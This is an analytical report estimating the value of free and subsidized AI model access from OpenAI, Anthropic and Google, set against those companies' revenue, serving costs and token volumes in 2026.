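If OpenAI makes 1,000 awards a year at $1,000 each, they would cost at most $1 million. If its fellowship has 20 members who each get $15,000 a month for five months, their computing would cost at most $1.5 million. The table also includes similar estimates for Anthropic, with every assumed number marked.

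| Program | Recipients in a year | Amount for each | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Researcher Access Program | 1,000 awards (**assumed**) | $1,000 | $1 million |
| OpenAI, Safety Fellowship | 20 fellows (**assumed**) | $15,000 a month (**assumed**) for five months | $1.5 million |
| Anthropic, External Researcher Access Program | 1,000 awards (**assumed**) | $1,000 | $1 million |
| Anthropic, Fellows Program | 100 fellows (**assumed**) | $15,000 a month for four months | $6 million |

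The total is $9.5 million, about 5% of the $185 million that the two companies have pledged purely as credits for cyber defense. Actual use is probably lower, because some credits will expire unspent and Anthropic's fellows will spend part of their allowance on things other than Claude. If we assume that half of that allowance goes to Claude, the total falls to $6.5 million.

The estimate depends most on the number of recipients, which is also the least certain input. Even under an extreme assumption, however, the $1,000 grants add up to a fairly modest sum. If Anthropic received 3,000 applications a month (an assumed number) and approved every one, it would award $36 million in credits a year, about a third of the maximum it pledged to Project Glasswing alone.

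Evaluators have no similar ceiling, because neither METR's arrangements nor the EU code includes a published limit. A developer would give away $6 million in a year if it gave 10 evaluators $600,000 of use each, but only $150,000 if it gave three evaluators $50,000 each. All four inputs are assumed, although $600,000 is the value of the credits stolen from METR. The results differ by a factor of 40, so free access for evaluators could be a minor addition to the research programs or one of the largest parts of the total.

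### How the grants compare with use by developers' own staff

A $1,000 grant is small next to what developers' own researchers use. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At that rate, the grant, meant to last up to a year, would run out in less than half a day. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day and would spend the grant in about 20 minutes of an eight-hour day.

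The gap has grown quickly. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (2026), put the median at just over $600 a day in mid-August, and at that rate the maximum grant would have lasted more than a day and a half. By September the median had reached $1,500, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, while the maximum grant is still $1,000.

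Fellows are better off, but they still have less than OpenAI's staff. An allowance of $15,000 a month is about $700 per working day, or 30% of the October median. The $1.5 million ceiling for OpenAI's fellowship would cover 30 researchers at the median for about a month.

The gap is just as large in tokens. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's heaviest internal user goes through about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user*. At GPT-6 Astra's list price of $10 per million input tokens, a $1,000 grant buys 100 million tokens, so it would take all 1,000 of the assumed awards to match that person's monthly use. That use would probably cost less than $1 million at list price, however, because much of it is likely to be repeated input, which is discounted.

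OpenAI's staff are an imperfect comparison for outside researchers. The company counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Many of them use AI agents all day to write code and run experiments for new models, which differs from a typical outside safety study. Outside researchers may also have other funding, which would let them use more AI than a grant provides.

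A stronger objection is that many safety studies need few tokens. A hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, with 500 tokens per question and 500 per answer, would cost $30 per run on GPT-6 Astra ($5 for input and $25 for output), so a $1,000 grant would pay for 33 runs. Credits may hardly matter for research on a model's inner workings, because it requires access to the model's internal calculations, which an ordinary API doesn't provide.

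OpenAI's FAQ has answers for researchers whose credits expired before they could use them all and for those who ran out before they finished. This fits both sides of the argument, but OpenAI doesn't report how many researchers are in either position.

Tests of AI agents cost much more than tests made up of short questions. In a hypothetical test with 100 tasks, five attempts per task and a cost of $20 per attempt, the total would be $10,000, or 10 full grants of $1,000. Researchers with only $1,000 are unlikely to propose such a test, so many outside studies may be small partly because the grants are small. The size of these studies is therefore not good evidence that researchers have as much access as they need.

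Safety researchers could also use agents to do the research itself, as OpenAI's staff do. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Outside researchers might not value agents as highly, but if they do, a study that needs few tokens for its experiments could still use many more to write the code and analyze the results.

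## Free access for academic scientists

OpenAI's free accounts for academic scientists could reach far more people than any of the safety programs. The company set a goal of 100,000 accounts in July 2026 and raised it to 200,000 in November, but it also moved new grants from a $200-a-month plan to a $20-a-month plan. At subscription prices, the expanded program is worth about $91 million a year, compared with $240 million for the original.

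### How the program changed between July and November

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Academic Researchers on July 29 with 10,000 accounts. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, each approved researcher could invite up to four collaborators from the same institution. The company told Axios that participants would get a year of access roughly equivalent to ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan.

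OpenAI counts every collaborator toward the program's total of 100,000 accounts, so the program would have 100,000 members, not 500,000, even if each researcher brought four others. In that case, the accounts would go to only 20,000 teams.

By August 10 OpenAI had more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 accounts. It put new applicants on a waitlist and chose the first group by lottery. If every winner brought four collaborators, only 2,000 applicants, about 15%, would have won.

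About 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined by mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026). On November 16, OpenAI raised its target and announced 50,000 new grants, this time first-come, first-served. According to OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, each grant gives the recipient and up to two collaborators free ChatGPT Plus. A full round would add 150,000 people and bring the total to 170,000, so reaching 200,000 would take at least one more round.

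Goel's *OpenAI to provide free ChatGPT access to researchers* lists Plus at $20 a month and Pro at $200. At those prices, the maximum value of one grant fell by 94%.

| | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 100,000 accounts | Up to 200,000 accounts |
| Equivalent plan | Pro, $200 a month | Plus, $20 a month |
| Accounts per grant | Up to five | Up to three |
| Length of a grant | 12 months | Up to 12 months |
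| Selection | Lottery | Order of application |
| Maximum value of a grant | $12,000 | $720 |

The $91 million estimate assumes that the first 20,000 people have Pro for a year ($48 million) and the other 180,000 have Plus ($43 million). People who joined earlier keep their original terms, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*.

A grant lasts 12 months from when OpenAI sets up the recipient's account. Everyone on the team shares the same end date, so a collaborator who joins nine months in gets only three months of access. The phrase "through 2027" refers to the rollout, not to the length of anyone's access.

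EconoTimes reports that OpenAI made the switch because most participants in the pilot would have stayed within the limits of Plus. If so, the Pro price greatly overstates what most of them used, and they lost much less value than the difference in price suggests. Researchers who exceeded those limits lose the most under the new terms.

### What the $250 million includes

The accounts are part of OpenAI's commitment of "more than $250 million through 2027" to outside scientific research. The commitment also covers NextGenAI, a $50 million program for research institutions, and OpenAI's work on the Genesis Mission, through which the US Department of Energy brings AI to researchers at national laboratories and universities. OpenAI states a separate amount only for NextGenAI.

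Much of the commitment is not cash, although R&D World calls it a "funding initiative". NextGenAI alone consists of research grants, computing resources and API access, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Launches $50M Grant Program for Academic Research*. The mix makes sense for science because a university can't pay a doctoral student's salary in ChatGPT accounts, a lab that screens thousands of molecules automatically needs API credits, and a professor who wants help reading papers needs an account. But it makes the total hard to interpret, because a dollar's worth of model use usually costs OpenAI less than a dollar to provide.

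The amounts also don't match the stated total well at subscription prices. The original 100,000 accounts would be worth $240 million, and adding NextGenAI makes $290 million before any work with the Energy Department. That is technically "more than $250 million", but OpenAI more likely valued the accounts below the Pro price or expected some to go unused. Under the November terms, the accounts and NextGenAI come to only $141 million, so at least $109 million would have to come from the Energy Department work, programs OpenAI hasn't listed or a different way of valuing accounts.

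OpenAI started NextGenAI in March 2025, 16 months before it announced the larger commitment, and may have spent part of the $50 million by then. If so, spreading the full $250 million over the 17 months from August 2026 through 2027 would overstate the monthly amount.

OpenAI has also given $5 million to a Simons Foundation initiative that helps mathematicians check and build on results produced by AI. EconoTimes doesn't report whether this is part of the $250 million. The gift is cash, so it counts toward the subsidy total only if it pays for model use.

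### Credits from Anthropic and Google, and a national program

Anthropic supports scientists with credits instead of accounts. Its AI for Science program launched in May 2025, offering each project up to $20,000 in API credits over six months. That maximum is 20 times Anthropic's usual grant for safety research and would pay for 83 ChatGPT Plus accounts for a year. If we assume 100 projects received awards, the credits would total at most $2 million.

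Google's support is mostly cash. In November 2024 Google.org, the company's charitable arm, announced a science fund of $20 million in cash and $2 million in cloud credits. The credits can pay for storage and processors as well as Gemini, Google's family of AI models, so they probably subsidize well under $2 million of model use.

Developers have also contributed to the National AI Research Resource, a US program that gives researchers computing power, data and models. The National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society, and up to $250,000 more in model access or ChatGPT accounts for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Anthropic offered Claude to researchers working on climate change but gave no dollar figure. Microsoft contributed $20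 million in credits for its Azure cloud, but these covered general computing as well as models.

These offers are one to three years old, and some have probably ended. Even at their maximum, they are worth much less than OpenAI's accounts at subscription prices.

### Why an account is harder to value than a credit

A free account, unlike a credit, has no running bill. Two scientists with identical accounts can differ in their use by a factor of a hundred, and the difference would not appear in the program's terms.

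A subscription price doesn't solve the problem. It works for a business because light users pay for more than they use, which makes up for the heavy users. People who buy Plus have decided it is worth $20 a month, but scientists who get it free haven't had to make that decision, so many of them may rarely use it. But a program for active researchers might also attract people with unusually demanding work.

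The accounts in the July program also didn't come with API credits, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI announces free ChatGPT access for academic researchers*. A scientist who wants her own software to send 10,000 questions to a model would have to pay for that separately or apply to another program.

Some free accounts probably replace paid ones. Universities that already buy ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's plan for institutions, manage the free access through their existing workspaces, and individual scientists may cancel a personal subscription once they get free access. Accepting scientists in the order they apply could make this more common, because keen ChatGPT users are likely to hear of the program early.

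### One round of grants, valued twice

The November round shows how much the method matters. At the subscription price, the calculation is short:

**50,000 grants × 3 accounts × $20 a month × 12 months = $36 million**

The total would reach this maximum only if OpenAI awarded every grant and every recipient invited two collaborators on the first day. If recipients invited an average of one collaborator each, the total would be $24 million.

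The second method estimates how many tokens the same accounts would use and prices them at API rates. Suppose an average message uses 5,000 input tokens, including earlier parts of the conversation, and 1,000 output tokens, including hidden reasoning. At GPT-6 Astra's list price, the input and the output cost 5 cents each, so a message costs 10 cents.

OpenAI reported that in July about 1.3 million people a week were using ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, and that they sent about 8.4 million messages a week, or 6.5 each. At 10 cents a message, this usage would cost $34 a year per person, or $5 million a year for 150,000 accounts.

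Participants in the pilot used ChatGPT more. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) covers the scientific messages of 1,819 of them. NDTV's *OpenAI Offers Free ChatGPT Plus To Indian Researchers For 1 Year* reports more than 580,000 messages, an average of 319 per scientist. If they sent these over the full 100 days from the program's launch to the date of the study, they averaged about 22 a week. That rate gives $114 a year per account, or $17 million in total.

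The true rate was probably higher, since only people who joined at launch had accounts for the full 100 days. If the messages came from only six weeks of use, the average was 53 a week, and the round would be worth $41 million, which is more than its value at the subscription price.

The cost per message is just as uncertain. Liao and colleagues found that over half of the average scientist's messages were for reading and writing. Uploading a 9,000-word paper adds about 12,000 input tokens, which cost 12 cents before the model writes anything. Routing simple questions to cheaper models would lower the cost.

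An agent can read files, write code and run it for hours after a single request, and neither message count measures that work. If 10% of the accounts belong to people who run agents and use $2,400 worth of tokens a year ($10 a day on 240 days), and the rest belong to light users, the round is worth $41 million, of which the heavy users account for $36 million. If only 1% are heavy users, the total falls to $9 million, even though the typical scientist's use is the same.

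| Method | Value per account per year | Value of 150,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Plus subscription price | $240 | $36 million |
| API price, light use (6.5 messages a week) | $34 | $5 million |
| API price, pilot average (at least 22 messages a week) | $114 | $17 million |
| API price, 1% heavy users (**assumed**), the rest light | $57 | $9 million |
| API price, 10% heavy users (**assumed**), the rest light | $270 | $41 million |

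Some heavy use is likely. The academic program includes Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users run at least three agents at the same time at some point each week. The share of individual users who asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold during the first half of 2026. Heavy use is probably less common among scientists overall, because these figures cover only people who already use an agent.

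Scientists also vary widely in how often they use AI. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists for Google and found that nearly half use some form of AI every day.

Usage limits keep the heaviest accounts from completely dominating the total. Someone who used as much as OpenAI's median researcher, $2,400 a day, would presumably reach a Plus account's limits well before the end of the first week. But OpenAI can change the limits, and the program's terms allow them to differ between awards.

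These figures are all at list price, and OpenAI's own cost is probably much lower. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how*, argues that cheaper inference allows the company to give so much away. Anthropic's serving cost in the first half of 2026 was 14.6 cents per dollar of sales. If OpenAI's ratio were the same, the $17 million of use would cost it about $2.5 million.

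The accounts may be worth far more to the scientists than any of these amounts. Those in Google's survey reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI, and the time saved over a year is worth much more than $240. But paying customers also get more value from a model than they pay for, and revenue doesn't include that extra value, so the comparison with revenue should leave it out for scientists too.

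### What OpenAI gets in return

OpenAI also benefits from the program. SiliconANGLE (2026) suggests it could help the company sell more to universities. Critics cited in IBTimes UK's *Experts Warn OpenAI's Free AI for 100,000 Scientists* describe it as a way to tie a generation of scientists to OpenAI's tools before rivals can reach them.

The terms partly support this view. In the July round, approved applicants had to enter a valid payment card even though they owed nothing, as is common with free trials. OpenAI can also study how participants use ChatGPT, though by default it doesn't train models on their data. The accounts still count as subsidized access, but the commercial benefit is a reason not to treat their full value as a donation.

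### The request for weights and training data

Computer scientists can apply for free accounts through OpenAI's program, but Axios points out that the program doesn't address a central request from researchers who study AI, which is access to model weights and training data. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers.

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine the calculations behind an answer, alter them to see what changes, and keep an exact copy of the model so that others can repeat the experiment. Those who have the training data can check whether it contained the solution to a test problem. An account allows none of this, because its user sees only what the model writes and the developer can replace the model at any time. Researchers therefore argue that limited access hampers reproducibility, safety research and independent evaluation.

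OpenAI and Anthropic reply that restricting access to the weights helps prevent misuse. Someone who has a model's weights can train it further to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take back copies that have spread. This is a strong argument against publishing a dangerous model's weights, but a weaker one against letting vetted researchers study them on the developer's own computers, where they could run experiments without taking a copy. The risk of misusing the weights also doesn't explain why researchers can't inspect training data, though developers may have commercial and legal reasons to keep that data private.

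## What frontier developers earn from selling model use

From July through September 2026, Anthropic took in $16.96 billion and OpenAI roughly $10 billion. These are the best recent figures to compare with the subsidies, but OpenAI's is less reliable because it comes from press reports of what the company told investors, while Anthropic's comes from a public filing with the US securities regulator. The two companies also count sales through cloud providers differently, so their total of about $27 billion is only approximate. Google's revenue from its models can't be separated from its other revenue.

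### Anthropic's public filing

The most reliable figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on October 26 with accounts through June. A week later, its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) extended the accounts through September.

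Anthropic's recognized revenue for 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports revenue of $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third. The total for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion.

US rules require an auditor to check the annual accounts in such a filing, but the nine-month figures are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic still has a strong reason to get them right, because investors can sue over false statements in a filing.

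In October, before the amendment, Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* cited people familiar with an investor presentation who put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. That leaked figure was within 1% of the one Anthropic later filed. This is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's numbers, which come from the same kind of source.

Anthropic earned 3.7 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is nearing saturation. If so, the third quarter would be a fair guide to the months after it.

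Most of Anthropic's revenue, and probably nearly all of it, comes from model use. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that the company earns its revenue mainly from subscriptions and from the use of its models and products. Subscriptions, about a fifth of the total, are harder to compare with subsidized access because their flat fee doesn't vary with use.

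Large businesses account for most of Anthropic's revenue. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the 12 months to September. Together they contributed $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. The other 26% came from roughly 40 million smaller customers, who paid an average of about $230, close to the $240 annual price of Claude Pro. Five customers, which Anthropic did not name, supplied about a quarter of its nine-month revenue.

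Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. At that rate, they supplied $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the nine-month total, which is more than OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged to cyber defenders. These customers probably include other AI labs that train their own models on Claude's answers. Their spending is still paid model use, so it belongs in the comparison, but Anthropic would lose some of it by enforcing its rules.

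### Sales through cloud providers

Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts. The cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, these sales produced 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. That is about $7.8 billion for the half year.

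When a customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full payment as revenue and the provider's fee as an expense. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. If a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $20, Anthropic would report $100 of revenue and OpenAI would report $80 for the same use. Both methods comply with US accounting rules.

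The size of the fee is uncertain. A Reuters analysis in Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) puts it at about 16% of Anthropic's revenue through cloud partners, which would be $1.25 billion for the first half of 2026. But Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's fees to channel partners, which include the cloud providers, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If all the increase went to cloud providers, they kept about 35% of what their customers paid for Claude. Fees may have risen since the period that Reuters examined, or the 16% may be a share of Anthropic's total revenue, since $2.7 billion is 17% of that total.

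Under OpenAI's method, Anthropic's first-half revenue would therefore fall from $16.29 billion to somewhere between $13.5 billion and $15 billion.

Anthropic's way of counting revenue is better for comparison with subsidies valued at list price, because it includes everything customers pay. OpenAI's revenue figure leaves out part of what its customers pay, so comparing a subsidy with that figure makes the subsidy look somewhat larger than it should.

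### OpenAI's revenue and its run rate

OpenAI has published no accounts, but its audited statement for 2025 gives revenue of $13.07 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that the statement became public through the writer Ed Zitron and that the Financial Times verified it. OpenAI filed a confidential prospectus in June 2026 but has since postponed its listing until 2027.

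The 2026 figures come from what OpenAI told investors. Revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, attributes the third-quarter figure to a person familiar with the matter. The Wall Street Journal, which viewed company documents, gives the same figure.

On September 29, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Axios corrected this to $50 billion. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*, OpenAI again gave investors the $50 billion figure in November, as its run rate at the end of September.

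A company that earned $10 billion in three months can truthfully report a run rate of $50 billion. The usual calculation is:

**Run rate = revenue in the latest month × 12**

A run rate of $50 billion means that OpenAI took in about $4.2 billion in September. Its average for the quarter was only $3.3 billion a month, because July and August were smaller. According to the September report, the run rate had grown more than 70% since the start of the quarter, so if it ended at $50 billion, it began at about $29 billion. With steady growth, it would have averaged about $40 billion, which comes to $9.9 billion for the quarter, almost exactly what OpenAI reported.

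A run rate of $70 billion at the end of the quarter fails the same test. The run rate would have started the quarter at $41 billion and averaged $56 billion, which gives $14 billion in revenue for the quarter, $4 billion more than OpenAI recorded.

Press accounts disagree about where the extra $20 billion came from. Axios and Reuters attribute it mainly to an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, which counts partner sales in full. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* also mentions the two methods but adds a simpler cause, that investors counted some growth twice. They had estimated a run rate of $40 billion in August, heard from OpenAI that revenue had grown by 70%, and got $68 billion by adding that growth to a base that already included some of it.

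If the first account is right, OpenAI's customers were paying 40% more than its revenue shows. That would be a large adjustment, since counting partner sales in full raises Anthropic's first-half revenue by at most about 21%, even though almost half of its sales go through cloud providers. For OpenAI's adjustment to be twice as large, it would have to sell more through partners or give them a larger share of each sale. If the second account is right, the $70 billion is simply a mistake. Investors who tried to compare the two companies on the same basis decided they didn't have enough information, according to 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, a Chinese article that relays Bloomberg's reporting. The $10 billion is therefore the better figure for the third quarter, and $14 billion is a generous upper limit on what customers paid.

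Run rates can be far above a year's actual revenue when a company is growing fast:

| Company and year | Run rate around year-end | Revenue for the year | Run rate divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | More than $9 billion | $4.59 billion | 2.0 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $20 billion | $13.07 billion | 1.5 |
| OpenAI, 2026 (forecast) | $70 billion or more | About $35 billion | 2.0 |

Dividing OpenAI's 2026 subsidies by its forecast run rate would make them look half as large as they are. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran, whom 董 cites, compares focusing on run rates to studying a kindergartner's report card.

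A run rate can be lower than the revenue that follows. Anthropic's was $65 billion at the end of July, and its third-quarter revenue works out to $68 billion a year. The two are close because July fell within the quarter and growth had slowed.

### Why Google's revenue cannot be isolated

Google sells its Gemini models to businesses through Google Cloud, which had revenue of $30.7 billion in a recent quarter. That is more than Anthropic and OpenAI together earned in the third quarter, but it includes chip rental, data storage and many other services unrelated to Gemini. Google Cloud's model sales were therefore less than $30.7 billion that quarter, but the total doesn't show how much less.

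Adding Google Cloud's revenue to Anthropic's would also count some money twice. Google Cloud sells Claude and rents computing capacity to Anthropic, so part of what customers pay Anthropic for Claude becomes revenue for Google Cloud. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud from April 2026 to July 2033. Spread evenly, that would be about $4 billion a quarter, or 13% of Google Cloud's revenue. Current payments are probably lower, because Anthropic pays as Google delivers the capacity.

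For these reasons, the comparison with revenue is possible only for Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's gifts should stay out of it as well.

### What it costs to serve the models

Anthropic's filing gives the best evidence on serving cost, but reports of the company's margins range from about 40% to 85%, mostly because they subtract different costs. The table uses Tom's Hardware's figures for the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.29 billion, and Hindustan Times' figure for partner fees and marketing.

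| Costs subtracted from revenue | Amount | Left from each dollar of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 85 cents |
| Serving, partner fees and marketing | $5.6 billion | 66 cents |
| All computing, including training and research | $8.95 billion | 45 cents |

Only the first row measures serving cost. The last row includes the computing that Anthropic uses to train new models, do research and run Claude for its own staff. Tom's Hardware estimates that these activities cost at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026, about two and a half times the cost of serving customers.

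Counting all of a developer's computing as a cost of serving customers can greatly overstate that cost. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025. Its revenue that year was $4.59 billion. If all the computing had gone to customers, each dollar of model use would have cost $1.59 to provide. The reported cost was 88 cents even in the first half of that year, when serving was expensive.

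PitchBook (2026) may have run into the same problem when it estimated Anthropic's gross margin before the company's public filing. It used computing data to infer a margin of about 44% for the second quarter. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a product, so 44% implies a serving cost of 56 cents per dollar of sales. The filing implies about 15 cents for the first half of the year. PitchBook's figure is much closer to the last row of the table than to the first, which suggests that its computing data included training.

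The gap persisted in the third quarter. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. That was more than in the whole first half, and it left 42% of revenue. Business Standard reports a similar "compute margin" of more than 40%, and a gross margin of 85%. If the gross margin applies to the third quarter alone, serving customers cost about $2.5 billion, about a quarter of the spending on computing and infrastructure.

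The nine-month computing expense was about $18.9 billion. The $14.4 billion widely quoted in news reports is the increase from a year earlier.

The 85% margin depends on how Anthropic divides its computing costs. Anthropic runs everything on one shared pool of processors, and Tom's Hardware notes that it does not disclose how it splits the cost between serving, training and research. A company preparing to sell shares has a reason to prefer a split that makes its product look profitable. However, a moderate error in the split would change the margin only slightly. If a tenth of the $5.93 billion assigned to training, research and internal use went to serving customers, the cost of serving them would rise from 14.6 to 18 cents per dollar of sales, and the margin would fall to 82%.

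Price cuts don't seem to have reduced the margin. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, it said that a lower price and better efficiency had cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and that it had preserved its margins.

The average cost can still understate the cost of serving one more request. Anthropic attributes its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to $2 billion in charges for a donation-matching program and $5 billion of computing rented at short notice. This computing costs significantly more than capacity under long-term contracts and made up about half of the quarter's computing expense. Anthropic expects to rent more at short notice in the near term. If free use by researchers forces it to rent extra processors, that use costs more than 15 cents per dollar of usage at list price.

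OpenAI's serving cost is unknown. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that the company's operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. That loss includes training and every other expense. The leaked accounts for 2025 show that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, but not how much use that money paid for. OpenAI has also cut the prices of its latest models to win business customers. Unless the cost of running its models fell as fast as its prices, each dollar of sales now costs more to serve, so its ratio of serving cost to sales could be well above Anthropic's.

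## How many tokens the models process, paid and free

Google's APIs processed nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026. At list price, the $100 million in credits that Anthropic pledged to Project Glasswing would buy about 2 trillion tokens, or roughly an hour of that traffic. OpenAI's $1 billion pledge would buy about 26 hours. Both estimates assume that recipients pay full price for all their input. Rereading the same text costs a tenth as much, so if recipients mostly run agents that do this, the same money buys almost ten times as many tokens.

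### Volumes that Google and OpenAI report

Alphabet, Google's parent company, updates its API token count with each quarter's results. Google reported 7 billion tokens a minute in October 2025. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the count reached nearly 32 billion a year later, after growing 40% in the last three months. OpenAI's API handled 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption*. OpenAI (2026) reported more than 15 billion on March 31, 2026, when it announced a $122 billion funding round.

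| Date | Google's APIs, tokens a minute | OpenAI's API, tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 7 billion | 6 billion |
| Early 2026 | More than 10 billion | – |
| March to April 2026 | 16 billion | More than 15 billion |
| May 2026 | About 19 billion | – |
| July 2026 | About 22 billion | – |
| October 2026 | Nearly 32 billion | – |

The two companies' APIs were about the same size in the spring. OpenAI's March figure is now eight months old, and its traffic has probably grown a lot since. Its revenue rose from $2 billion a month in March to an average of $3.3 billion a month in the third quarter. If API traffic rose in proportion, it reached about 25 billion tokens a minute. It could be higher because OpenAI has cut prices, so each dollar of revenue now pays for more tokens.

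At 32 billion tokens a minute, Google's APIs process 1.9 trillion tokens an hour, 46 trillion a day and about 1.4 quadrillion a month (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). The 32 billion may be the average for the quarter or the rate at the end of it. If traffic rose steadily from 22 billion to 32 billion tokens a minute over the quarter, the average was only about 27 billion.

In May, *I/O 2026*, by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), put the total for all Google products at more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier. The APIs accounted for about a quarter of that, as they did in October 2025, when the total was 1.3 quadrillion. If their share is still about a quarter, the total is now between 5 and 6 quadrillion a month. Most of the tokens outside the APIs presumably come from Google's own products, such as the Gemini app and AI Overviews,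 the generated summaries that more than 2.5 billion people see above search results each month.

Confusing Google's token total for all products with its API traffic can badly distort a comparison. In October 2025, OpenAI's API processed about 260 trillion tokens a month, equal to a fifth of Google's total for all products but 86% of the traffic on Google's APIs. PYMNTS reports that Barclays analyst Ross Sandler had to piece together figures like these. He concluded that Google processed the most tokens "by a wide margin", although OpenAI's consumer products used more than twice as many as Gemini.

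Anthropic's filing reports the company's own use of Claude in dollars, not tokens. At list price, the value of that use first exceeded monthly staff costs, excluding stock-based pay, in April 2026, according to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. That value grew more than 250-fold between January and September. These figures cover only use by Anthropic's staff, and its customers' token use can only be estimated from revenue.

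### What a token count includes

The announcements don't define exactly which tokens count. A total for tokens "processed" would normally include both a model's input and its output. It probably also includes cached input, which is repeated text that OpenAI bills separately at a discount.

Cached input matters most for agents, because an agent sends the whole history of a task back to the model at every step. Suppose an agent starts with 50,000 tokens of code and instructions and takes 20 steps. Each step adds 1,000 tokens, half of them written by the model and half returned by its tools. Over the whole task the model reads 1.19 million tokens and writes 10,000, but only 69,000 of the tokens it reads are new. The task therefore totals 1.2 million tokens with cached input and 79,000 without it.

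The totals probably include hidden reasoning too, since developers bill it as output. The amount of reasoning depends on the model's settings as well as the question. OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models, lists GPT-6.1 Sol Pro as GPT-6.1 Sol set to reason for longer, and a typical request to Pro costs several times more. Token counts can therefore rise sharply even if people ask no more questions.

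Developers' own staff also use many tokens. Google's internal developer tools processed half a trillion tokens a day in March and more than 3 trillion a day in May, or about 2 billion a minute. Axios reported that one OpenAI employee uses about 100 billion a month. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* limited Google's API count to "direct API use by our customers", which excludes staff. In July, *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) referred only to "our model APIs". If Google had begun to include its developer tools, they would have made up about 11% of API traffic in May. The looser wording is weak evidence of such a change, and even if Google made it, most of the growth since October 2025 would have come from customers.

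The counts also treat a token on a small, cheap model the same as one on the most expensive model. In OpenAI's price list for its faster service, a million input tokens cost $0.20 on GPT-6 Luna and $20 on GPT-6 Astra. Much of Google's traffic probably goes to its cheaper models, since Pichai reported "tons of demand" for the low-cost Flash models. Free users of the Gemini app have had only Flash-Lite, a lighter version, since October 9.

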